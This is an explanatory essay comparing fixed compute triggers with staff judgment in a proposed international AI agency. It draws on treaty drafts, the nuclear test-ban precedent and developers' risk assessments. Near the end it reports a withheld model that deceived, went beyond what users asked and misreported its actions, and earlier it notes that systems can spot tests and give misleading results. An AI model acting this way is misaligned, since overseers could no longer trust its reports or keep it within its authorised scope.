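# Fixed technical triggers versus staff judgment in an international AI agency

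## What a trigger is and who acts on it

An international AI agency is a proposed body through which states would jointly monitor the most powerful AI systems and restrain them where necessary. No such agency exists as of December 2026. Proposals differ on how it should recognise a case that calls for an inspection, a pause or a ban. Some rely on a fixed trigger, also called a bright line, which is a criterion stated in advance, usually a number. Crossing it brings a set consequence without further judgment. Others would have the agency act when its own experts find that a particular system is dangerous. A third group combines the two.

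In a hypothetical case, a laboratory notifies the agency that it has begun training a new model. The run will take about seven and a half weeks and 9 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the agency's founding treaty sets a threshold of 10²⁶. In the fourth week, the laboratory reports that a saved copy of the half-trained model is already better at breaking into computer systems than anyone there had expected. The laboratory also wants to add a second training phase that will take another 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The agency has to decide whether the run may continue.

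Two bodies inside the agency would act on a trigger. The secretariat is the permanent expert staff of engineers, inspectors and lawyers, led by a Director-General. The council is made up of representatives of the member states and takes the political decisions. (The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has this structure, though it calls its council a Board of Governors.) The secretariat will usually know more about the model, but the council represents the governments that would have to enforce an order against the laboratory and deal with the consequences. The wording of the trigger in the treaty determines how much either body has left to decide.

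### What the agency could measure

A language model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer shows the model a stretch of text, the model predicts what comes next, and the computer nudges the parameters so that the next prediction will be slightly better. Engineers count the arithmetic in floating-point operations, or FLOP, where one operation is a single addition or multiplication. The total for a run is its training compute. A common rule of thumb puts it at

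training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where a token is a word or a piece of one. The model needs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and the computer needs about four more to work out the correction. With 600 billion parameters and 25 trillion tokens, the imaginary run comes to 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

An inspector can check that figure against the number of chips and how long they ran. Suppose the laboratory has 50,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and runs them at 40 per cent of that peak. Together they perform 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and need 52 days to finish the run. If the laboratory had reported half the compute and the chips still ran for 52 days, it would have to explain the difference. An agency can also calculate the compute from the plans before the run starts.

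A language model first learns to predict text, in a phase called pretraining. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly created in 2025, describes pretraining as learning from the traces of human culture, such as texts, images and code. The panel distinguishes this from learning by interaction with the world, which underlies reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning usually comes after pretraining. The model attempts tasks, such as programming problems, each one many times. Software or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. This can make a model much better at reasoning and long tasks without much new text.

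The laboratory's second phase is of this kind, and the treaty does not make clear how to count it. The run is legal at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the threshold covers only pretraining, but it will exceed the threshold, at 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, if all of its compute counts.

A capability evaluation tries to measure what a model can do, which is much closer to what the agency cares about than the compute used to train it. Testers set the model tasks relevant to a danger, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw or correcting a faulty laboratory protocol, and record how often it succeeds, often alongside the results of human experts. But the score depends on which tasks the testers include, how many attempts they allow, what tools they give the model and how hard they work to draw out its best performance. Evaluations also need a model to test, so the agency can't have a result before the training run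 begins, and during the run it can have only a provisional one from a saved copy. The panel calls evaluation methods underdeveloped and warns that leading systems are getting better at recognising a test and producing misleading results.

### Five parts, and room for judgment in each

A trigger has five parts: what it measures, the threshold, who does the measuring, what happens when a case crosses the threshold, and who may change the threshold later. Discretion, a decision-maker's freedom to choose between outcomes that the rules allow, can exist in any of the five parts. A number fixes only the threshold, so a trigger that contains one can still leave discretion in the other four.

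As the imaginary training run showed, applying the measure can require judgment. Someone has to decide whether "training compute" includes reinforcement learning, abandoned attempts, or the operations an older model used to write practice problems for the new one, even though the term sounds like a plain physical quantity. If the treaty doesn't specify this, whoever decides what to count also decides whether the laboratory has crossed the threshold. The threshold may be a number, as in several draft AI treaties, or a phrase such as "a scale that poses a serious risk", which leaves the exact level undefined until a case arises.

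The laboratory, the agency's inspectors or an outside firm can do the measuring. For compute, the choice matters mainly as a guard against false reporting, since two honest people who agree on what to count should get similar figures. When the task is to evaluate a model's capabilities, the choice can also affect the result, because even honest teams may disagree. According to the panel, most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, and institutions for independent assessment are still at an early stage. A new secretariat would therefore probably have to rely on the laboratories' own testers for some years, which would give those testers a share in its judgment whatever the treaty's terms.

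The consequences of crossing a threshold depend heavily on whether the rule uses "shall" or "may". An agency that "shall" suspend any run above 10²⁶ FLOP has no discretion once a run crosses that line, whereas one that "may" suspend it has to discuss whether to do so, which gives power to whoever chairs the discussion. A threshold that only requires a laboratory to submit a form can be far less accurate than one that requires it to switch off its chips, because catching a harmless run leads only to an afternoon's paperwork.

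The power to change the threshold is easy to overlook because it doesn't affect today's case. Changing it by a treaty amendment that every member state must ratify can take years, while a council vote could take weeks and a technical update by the Director-General an afternoon. If the Director-General may revise the threshold every six months, it is still fixed for a laboratory, which can look it up and plan around it until the next revision, but it hardly constrains the secretariat.

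Some AI developers already use a kind of trigger. The panel reports that leading developers have begun to restrict the deployment of models that exceed risk thresholds the developers defined themselves. The company chooses what to measure, sets the threshold and can change it. An international agency would take some of these decisions away from the company, and the debate between fixed triggers and staff judgment is about who should make them instead.

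### Rules and standards

Lawyers have long argued over a more general form of this choice, between rules and standards. They distinguish the two by when the law's content is decided. A rule's content is set in advance, as in a ban on driving faster than 100 kilometres an hour. If the law instead bans driving at an unreasonable speed, it is a standard, and a court decides after the fact whether a particular driver broke it. The distinction has little to do with length or complexity. A tax code may run to thousands of pages and consist mostly of rules, while a standard can fit in one word.

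Rules and standards overlap in practice. A speed limit with an exemption for "emergencies" is a rule that contains a standard. Courts that apply a "reasonable speed" standard for thirty years produce a body of decisions that drivers' lawyers can consult almost like a table of speed limits. An AI agency that began with expert judgment might similarly drift toward fixed rules, as laboratories learned which findings to expect.

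A rule targets a proxy for the harm its makers worry about, and the two never match exactly. A speed limit can forbid driving at 110 kilometres an hour on an empty motorway, where it may endanger nobody, which lawyers call over-inclusion. It can also allow driving at 90 in fog, where it may kill, which they call under-inclusion. A trigger for AI training runs is over-inclusive when it covers a run that would not produce a dangerous model, such as one for an enormous model that only forecasts the weather. It is under-inclusive when it misses a run that would, such as one for a modest model trained on data about how to make viruses more transmissible.

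Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. If the drafters lower it from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP, the agency will miss fewer dangerous runs but stop more weather models. To reduce both errors at once, the drafters need either a better proxy for danger or someone with the authority to consider other evidence.

A standard avoids this mismatch in its wording because it names the danger itself, as in "no laboratory shall train a model that poses an unacceptable risk". But the experts who apply it may misjudge the model, treat similar laboratories differently or give way to a powerful government, and a laboratory cannot be sure beforehand what they will decide. Deciding case by case is also slow and expensive, though the expense might be bearable for a handful of very large runs a year. Only evidence can show whether relying on experts would lead to fewer mistakes than using a well-chosen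 number.

### A finding is not yet a decision

Suppose the secretariat examines the half-trained model and concludes that it can break into a typical hospital network without human help. This is a capability finding, a conclusion about what a system can do and how dangerous that is. It may be wrong, and other experts can test it. Deciding whether the run must stop also requires judging how much risk the member states will accept, what the world would lose without the model, whether a laboratory outside the treaty is about to build the same thing, and whether a lighter measure would be enough. Expertise in machine learning does not qualify anyone to make all of these judgments on behalf of governments.

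The two are not fully separate. Whether a system can break into a hospital network is mostly a matter of fact, but calling it "dangerous" requires a judgment about which harms count and how likely they have to be. A secretariat that wanted a particular outcome could interpret the word to favor it.

These two steps can be combined in any way, but much of the debate proceeds as if a number always led to automatic action and a finding always led to deliberation. A treaty could provide that a run above 10²⁶ FLOP stops at once, or that it goes to the council for a decision on its merits. It could also provide that a run stops at once when the Director-General finds it dangerous, or that the finding goes to the council as advice. If the Director-General's finding stops a run automatically, the experts in effect make the political decision as well. Intermediate forms also exist. Under the European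 Union's rules, for example, crossing a compute figure creates a presumption that the developer may rebut.

### Where things stand in December 2026

Only a small part of this exists at the international level, and that part produces findings. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created the scientific panel, calls for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, with shorter briefs as needed. Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, must disclose conflicts of interest and cannot be UN employees. Their task is to synthesise existing research on non-military AI, so they do not test models for the UN. The resolution gives them no power to enter a laboratory, demand data or order anything. A preliminary report came out in July 2026, and the United Nations (2026) expects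 the first comprehensive one in 2027. The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments and other interested parties that lasts at most two days. The chairs of its 2027 session are to consult governments on priorities for international AI governance.

Even over a body this weak, states disputed who should influence the experts. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recounts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the bloc wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominations. The richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The AI panel's founding resolution does not require governments to approve summaries before publication, as the UN's climate panel does. Nearly everyone agreed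 on keeping the technology companies at a distance, yet by Oweke's count, four of the forty members work mainly for large American technology firms. The United States objected to how the UN had chosen the members. According to the Inquirer, its representative also said, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence. If the United States takes this view of a panel that only writes reports, it is unlikely to welcome a secretariat that can stop training runs.

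The latest push came on 23 November 2026, at the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety in Barbados. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to "develop within the next year" a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), an AFP report in The Express Tribune. The UN's own news service gave a more cautious account of the same day in *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), carried by allAfrica, in which Guterres asked states to "begin discussions" on such a framework. He may well have said both, but finishing a framework within a year is very different from starting talks on one.

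The UN news service lists shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models among the contents. A day later Guterres told the Security Council that states should agree on common baselines for frontier systems, common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and the safeguards those risks demand, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Of the five parts of a trigger, these proposals begin to cover what to measure and who should measure it, and they leave room for a threshold. They don't settle whether anyone could halt a training run, or who could change the threshold once states had set it. AFP's report described international regulation as unlikely while the United States and China compete for the lead. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and the UN had not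 yet selected a successor when he spoke in Bridgetown.

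## The case for fixed triggers

Several groups have drafted treaties that would ban training runs above a set amount of compute. One of the most detailed comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose researchers expect catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligent AI with present methods. Its paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, and Article IV of the draft agreement sets the limits on training.

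A laboratory needs no permission for a training run below 10²² FLOP. Sixteen H100s, a common AI chip, cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take roughly a week to reach that threshold, so hobbyists are unlikely to cross it by accident. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the laboratory must report its code, data and expected compute in advance, then wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP are illegal. A stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, the phases that follow pretraining, and to all further training of models that predate the treaty. Without it, a laboratory could keep improving one of the 50 to 100 models that had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of which are free to download.

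The draft also closes some of the gaps in the imaginary treaty described earlier. It counts any process that adjusts a model's parameters, including reinforcement learning, as training. It presumes that anyone who trains above the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so an accuser need not prove intent.

Article IV still leaves much to judgment. In the middle band, the inspectors may refuse a run, and the agency's staff may pause one that shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". Staff may also exempt projects such as medical AI from the ban, subject to a veto by the council, and the draft has a procedure for changing the numbers. But any run above 10²⁴ is illegal without an exemption, regardless of anyone's opinion of the model.

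Scher and colleagues chose compute because it is an available proxy, though they don't think it is the best measure of danger. They write that they "would prefer to limit training based on the capabilities of the trained system", but that nobody can confidently predict those capabilities before training. Their case is therefore that the agency is better off with a poor measure it can apply in time.

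### What rivals can check

The strongest reason to use a number is that two governments that distrust each other can both check it. If American experts found a Chinese model dangerous, Beijing would have to trust their tests or run its own, and both sides would be reluctant to reveal how they search for dangerous abilities. The number of chips used and the hours they ran are less sensitive, and either side can calculate the training compute from them. Scher and colleagues argue that numerical caps are common in treaties because they prevent disputes over what qualitative language means.

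In Chapter 8 of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) limits this argument to outright bans. He expects grey areas in managing ordinary powerful AI and wants strong institutions to deal with them. For prohibited development he wants definitions "as crisp as possible", and he thinks people can count and audit compute with little ambiguity once they have good rules.

Cheaper monitoring may also help an agreement last. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two rival countries and finds that it can hold only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. In Gan's worked example, the pause can hold through month 18.9, or through month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much.

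However, inspectors can only count the chips they know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that data centres are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tries to hide them. At 1,000, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a hotel. They cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents.

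How serious a problem hidden sites pose depends on the threshold. At 40 per cent of peak speed, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days, and one with 1,000 would take a month. The larger site would need nearly eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. A low threshold gives more protection against unexpectedly capable models, but it is much harder to enforce.

Counting the known chips is not simple either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes proposed accounting standards whose drafters concede that "technical ambiguities in how to perform this accounting create loopholes". *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) studies a related task, verifying how much of a company's compute goes to making models more capable. It concludes that basic company disclosures would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that stronger audits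 could limit the error to about 6 per cent. An error of that size would not matter for a run at half the threshold, but it could change the result for a run just below it.

### Acting before the model exists

An agency that waits for test results has to let someone build the model first. Scher and colleagues consider this too late for the most dangerous systems. Once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe through use alone, governments must control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains it, which requires more invasive measures. A compute limit applies to the plans for a training run, so an agency can act before the model exists. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, a talk on the treaty proposal, the speaker compares present AI development to driving towards a cliff edge in the fog, and suggests braking.

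The comparison supports stopping early, but the drafters can't use it to decide where to stop. If nobody knows where the edge is, nobody knows how far short of it 10²⁴ FLOP is. Scher and colleagues therefore deliberately chose a cautious figure, accepting that the ban will also catch harmless runs. Their limit is slightly below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025.

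A compute limit may also miss dangerous models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites work by Puri showing that models well below the usual thresholds can pose significant risks, and that lowering the thresholds enough to block attacks with such models would disrupt many innocent academic and business uses. A compute limit also takes no account of what happens during a run. In the imaginary run, the operation count would not have revealed the half-trained model's skill at breaking into computers.

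### Equal treatment, votes and lobbying

A fixed trigger applies the same number to every state, and a government may accept a limit more easily if its rival has the same one. The same limit can still affect countries very unequally. Under the MIRI draft, countries whose companies trained large models before the treaty would keep them, while latecomers could not train their own. American and Chinese inspectors would approve every training run in the middle band, including those in other countries. Latecomers might reasonably object that the treaty favors countries that got there first, which is also a criticism of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

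The case for acting without a vote is stronger under this draft than in most organisations, because the council initially consists of the United States and China and can act only by consensus. If the council had to agree that each large run was dangerous, either country could protect its own companies by refusing. If a ban is already in force, a refusal to agree leaves it in place.

But the council would still have to agree on how to respond to a breach. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, once the council confirms a violation, it may order extra monitoring, call for sanctions or require a state to give up hardware. Aguirre describes a more literally automatic trigger, in which chips carry out only a licensed amount of computation and then stop until they receive new permission. No vote would be needed to stop a run, but whoever issues the licences would have great power.

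A treaty can also set what happens if staff have not made a decision. In the published paper, a run in the middle band cannot start until the inspectors sign. Another version of the text, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the same numbers but lets the laboratory go ahead if the agency has not responded within 30 days, unless the agency extends the deadline.

Supporters also hope that a numerical trigger will leave less room for lobbying. A company that has spent a billion dollars on a training run has a strong reason to persuade the experts that its model is safe, and its government may help. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), writing about domestic regulation in *How to pace the US frontier*, think the ideal rule would set a maximum level of risk and have outside assessors enforce it. They call simpler limits imperfect proxies, but warn that the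 ideal rule would be less robust to a malicious or incompetent government because risk assessment is subjective.

The American legal philosopher Frederick Schauer gave a more general defence of binding rules in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). Suppose a restaurant bans dogs because they annoy the diners. The ban also keeps out a quiet dog that would annoy nobody. But if the manager lets in every dog that seems unlikely to cause trouble, the manager is judging each dog individually and the ban makes no difference. Schauer argued that a rule has force only if people follow it even in some cases where doing so doesn't serve its purpose. That can be worthwhile when the people applying the rule would make worse mistakes if they were free to choose. He saw rules largely as a way of allocating power between those who write them and those who apply them, though he allowed that an especially strong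 reason could override a rule.

Every laboratory above 10²⁴ FLOP will claim that its run is harmless, like the quiet dog in Schauer's example of a restaurant that bans dogs. Schauer's argument gives the agency a reason to apply the rule anyway, even though some of the laboratories will be right. The argument works less well for runs that are too small to count. Article IV also promises laboratories that runs below 10²² FLOP will be free of oversight, so inspectors who followed the rule just as strictly would leave such a run alone even if they heard something alarming about it. That mistake could do much more harm than turning away a customer with a quiet dog.

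Companies can still lobby over how to count operations, where to set the threshold, and what to exempt. The MIRI draft allows exemptions for "other activities deemed safe by the Director-General", which requires an expert to judge whether an activity is dangerous. The version on the book's website requires a two-thirds vote of the council for exemptions.

### A thousandfold spread

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which, all from 2025, name a compute level above which training would be illegal. Scher and colleagues set it at 10²⁴ FLOP and Al Ramiah and colleagues at 10²⁵. Aguirre chose 10²⁷, as did Miotti and colleagues in *A Narrow Path*. If compute thresholds were as objective as their supporters suggest, independent drafters might be expected to arrive at more similar figures.

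The imaginary laboratory, with its 50,000 chips, would reach the lowest of these limits in 14 hours, the next in six days and the highest in 19 months. On total compute alone, its planned run of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be a crime under two of the proposals and would need a licence under the other two. *A Narrow Path* would still forbid the run because it also limits speed to 10¹⁹ operations a second, and the laboratory's chips together work at twice that rate.

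Even one author's threshold can change this much. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP and regulation from 10²¹, and described the thresholds in the treaty text as "imperfect proxies". Two years later, the proposal Miotti wrote with colleagues set the ban a thousand times higher. The 2023 draft also defined FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, whereas Scher and colleagues count in 16-bit equivalents, so their 10²⁴ thresholds are not quite the same.

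Some of the spread reflects different aims. Scher and colleagues want to stop progress below the frontier of 2025 and leave a margin for better algorithms. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a thousandfold difference in compute would equal a little over six years of algorithmic progress. A drafter who expects danger later, or who cares more about the benefits of larger models, will choose a higher limit.

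The measurement can be objective even though the choice of threshold isn't. Inspectors from rival countries could agree that a run used 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations even if their governments disagreed about whether it should be legal. A fixed trigger moves the judgment about danger from the staff to the drafters, who make it once, before they know whose run it will stop. That is an advantage, but the drafters may still choose a bad threshold.

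Thomas Schelling, an American economist, gave a reason why the exact figure might matter less than having one. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Many chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. These were the best answers only because each person could expect the other to think of them. Schelling applied the idea to limits in war. Two enemies can tacitly agree to use no poison gas, but allowing a little would invite endless argument about how much. A side that crosses a conspicuous line also has reason to fear that the other will no longer respect any limit.

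This supports a ban more than it supports any particular number. "No gas" is conspicuous because zero is unlike every other amount. Powers of ten are round, but 10²⁴ is no rounder than 10²⁵ or 10²⁷, and the drafts suggest that no figure stands out on its own. A signed treaty could make one stand out, because each side would then know which number the other had in mind.

### The 150-kiloton limit

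Scher and colleagues cite a precedent for an arbitrary number taking on this role. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground tests of nuclear weapons larger than 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

The choice of 150 kilotons as the test limit had little to do with science. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) recount in *The Politics of Verification* that the head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, and President Nixon proposed 100 when he arrived in Moscow. Before the Soviets could answer, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger raised the figure to 150 because he had learned overnight that the Secretary of Defense would accept nothing lower. Monitors could have checked compliance with any of the three limits. Van der Vink and Paine, critics of US policy on test limits, think the government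 most likely chose 150 because it would interfere least with American weapons. The limit also removed a possible Soviet advantage, since large explosions in Nevada damaged buildings in Las Vegas while the Soviets had a remote Arctic site.

The limit did not take effect until 1976, and the two countries could test larger weapons until then. American tests reached about seven times the threshold. An AI treaty whose limits take effect after a delay might lead to a similar rush of large training runs.

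Neither country ratified the treaty until 1990, though both said they were observing it, and they carried out about 500 underground explosions between 1976 and then. The dispute was over how to measure them. Seismologists estimated the size of an explosion from the waves it sent through the Earth, using a formula of the form

magnitude = A + B log(yield) + correction for local geology.

The Americans had worked out A and B largely from explosions in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. Waves from the Soviet site in Kazakhstan lost less strength, so an explosion there looked larger than an equal one in Nevada. The size of the error was already apparent in 1965, when the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

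In 1977 the Air Force's scientific reviewers accepted that size estimates for Soviet tests needed a correction, but they recommended one about half as large as the data suggested, to avoid underestimating any test. Some Soviet tests therefore still looked too big, and from 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviets of "likely" violations. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated the violations as fact. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) blamed the accusations on a failure to account for geology. According to van der Vink and Paine, a few tests came out above 150 kilotons even with the best correction, but no more than random error would produce if every test had been legal.

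Officials also misused the margin of error. Seismic estimates were supposedly accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300. But a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or below, and a government planning to cheat could not know whether the estimate would be too high or too low.

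The Reagan administration wanted to replace seismology with a cable buried about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave would crush the cable as it spread. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, likewise judged remote seismic methods too inaccurate for effective verification. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union tried the cable on an American test in Nevada while Soviet scientists watched. It measured 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. The State Department said the test had complied, and the Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic instruments had measured 140 kilotons.

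The parties had foreseen some of this trouble. The Federation of American Scientists' history, *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, reproduces an understanding that one or two "slight, unintended breaches" a year would not count as violations, although either side could ask for consultations. The original treaty also provided for the parties to exchange data to calibrate the seismic estimates, but only after ratification, and they did not do so until 1988. New rules in 1990 provided for on-site inspection of tests planned to exceed 35 kilotons and use of the cable method for those planned to exceed 50, and the treaty came into force that December.

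A training run should be easier to measure than a distant explosion, because inspectors can examine the chips and the laboratory can stop at a chosen amount of compute. But compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, whereas the size of an explosion was close to what the two governments wanted to limit. The treaty is some evidence that rivals will respect an arbitrary number, but much weaker evidence that a number prevents disputes. The Nixon and Ford administrations accepted the factor-of-two error, reasoning that they would detect any sustained cheating and that a single oversized test would gain the Soviets little. The Reagan administration cited the same error as grounds for renegotiating the treaty.

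## The case for staff judgment

People who favor staff judgment argue that training compute is an imperfect measure of danger. They want the agency to assess what a system can do and how it tends to behave, and to treat training compute as one piece of evidence among others.

In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced a single model under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations must apply for access. Because the two are the same model, a trigger based on training compute would treat them alike, whereas staff could approve Fable for general release and restrict Mythos.

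Experts can also weigh conflicting evidence. If the agency could act only on the number, it would have to let the imaginary run continue, even though the half-trained model is good at breaking into computers. Its experts could ask how much help the testers gave the model, whether it succeeds on unfamiliar networks and how fast the skill is growing. They might then order a pause, or find that the test was too easy and let the laboratory continue.

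A list of triggers covers only the dangers its drafters thought of. Staff with a general duty to look for danger could act the first time a model did something nobody had listed.

Laboratories can also evade fixed triggers. Under a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, a laboratory can stop at 9.9 × 10²⁵, or divide the work into two runs and argue that they are separate. Staying below the limit does not help the laboratory if the agency can act when its experts believe that a model can break into a hospital network. This advantage of staff judgment shrinks once the experts settle on a standard set of tests, because laboratories can prepare for them. A laboratory will also know more about its model than the agency does, and can choose what to volunteer.

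### When a rule is worth writing

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), Kaplow, an economist and law professor at Harvard, compared the costs of the two kinds of law. Lawmakers have to do more research before they can issue a rule. A standard is cheap to issue, but everyone subject to it must work out what it requires, and a court must do similar work in each dispute. Lawmakers pay the extra cost of a rule once, while the savings recur with every case. On cost alone, a rule is therefore worth writing when

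number of cases × saving per case > extra cost of writing the rule.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a good numerical trigger costs $60 million more to research and negotiate than a phrase such as "unacceptable risk", and saves the agency and the laboratory a combined $1 million per case. The trigger recovers its extra cost after 60 cases, which takes two years at 30 frontier models a year. If better algorithms make it obsolete after 18 months, it will have saved only $45 million.

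The number of cases matters only if they are similar enough for one rule to settle them. Anthropic alone published risk findings on at least seven models between April and November 2026, and many of these decisions were alike. The company's safety policy sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, including the ability to automate AI research. Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 had not crossed the AI research threshold because it was less capable than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. Anthropic also assessed Claude Opus 5 partly by comparing it with Fable 5, a more capable model it had already judged. Like court precedents, these comparisons reduce the work needed for later decisions.

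Kaplow's test therefore favors judgment for the few models each year that go beyond anything the experts have seen, and rules for the many smaller, more routine training runs. But his formula leaves out the harm from wrong decisions, which for a frontier model could far outweigh the cost of expert meetings. If so, the agency should care mostly about which method leads to fewer serious mistakes.

Rules can be complex, and one for AI could take account of compute, training data and a dozen test scores. Comparing a careful expert review with a crude compute limit therefore makes judgment look better than comparing it with a more detailed rule would. In Kaplow's account, rules have another advantage, because people are more likely to follow a law if they can easily find out what it requires. A laboratory about to spend a billion dollars would value that certainty, though it would also have the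 resources to ask the agency first.

### The Mythos 5.2 decision

AI companies already make judgments much like those a secretariat would make. Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training produce and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one, as Anthropic put it in September 2026, if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing new weapons.

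In November Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold. Part of the evidence came from an exercise in which teams spent up to 16 hours using the model on a scientific problem. One problem involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare earths. Each group had 16 participants, and 13 in the bacteriophage group and 14 in the rare earths group said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September.

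Other evidence suggested the opposite. No report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited papers that were only loosely relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic had no formula for combining these results. It could have treated the jump from 8.4 days to 15 as a warning, but it gave more weight to the model's poor judgment.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the AI newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the decision but called such assessments "ultimately a function of vibes". He wanted to know what higher number would have crossed the threshold. He also doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in advance, because somebody will eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses. A finding that rests on those weaknesses could then become wrong overnight, even if the model hadn't changed. A fixed limit on test scores would have the same problem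 if the tests missed the workaround.

Anthropic described an earlier decision, on Mythos 5.1, in more detail. Experts tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. A 0 meant that it added nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, and a 4 meant that its insights were comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median score was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time, and no expert gave it a 4.

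In a separate exercise, five biologists, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an engineered fungus. Two of the biologists were experts in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' work apart, and the best team with a general microbiologist beat one of the teams with a plant disease expert on every measure.

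That result comes close to the higher threshold's description of a model that replaces scarce experts. Anthropic accepted that the generalists had largely closed the gap in this scenario, but concluded that the model had too few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgment and tended to make mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic still added the extra biology safeguards it had chosen for Mythos 5. A trigger with a single consequence would not have allowed this middle course, though a rule with several steps could have.

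The decision on Mythos 5.1 then served as a precedent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 ruled out the higher threshold because the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below that threshold.

A standard that sets a number still requires judgment, because people who accept the number can disagree about whether a company has reached it. In September Anthropic found that neither Mythos 5.1 nor Opus 5.5 had crossed its threshold for automating research, partly because it saw no sustained doubling of its own progress that it could attribute to AI. In November it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz disagreed, and cited an outside estimate that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3.

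### The model OpenAI withheld

OpenAI made the opposite kind of decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, confirming on 28 September 2026 that it would not release the model. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model had been due in October and was expected to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help. OpenAI therefore had a strong commercial reason to release it.

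*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception. It also went beyond what users had asked without checking back. It did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and the other of reporting what it had done, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026).

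Unless OpenAI had a fixed rule against any decline on those evaluations, someone had to decide how much decline was acceptable and whether the model's other improvements made up for it. Neither a compute limit nor a biology test would have revealed the problem, because it lay in the model's behaviour. An agency could have acted only if its treaty gave it a mandate broader than those two triggers.

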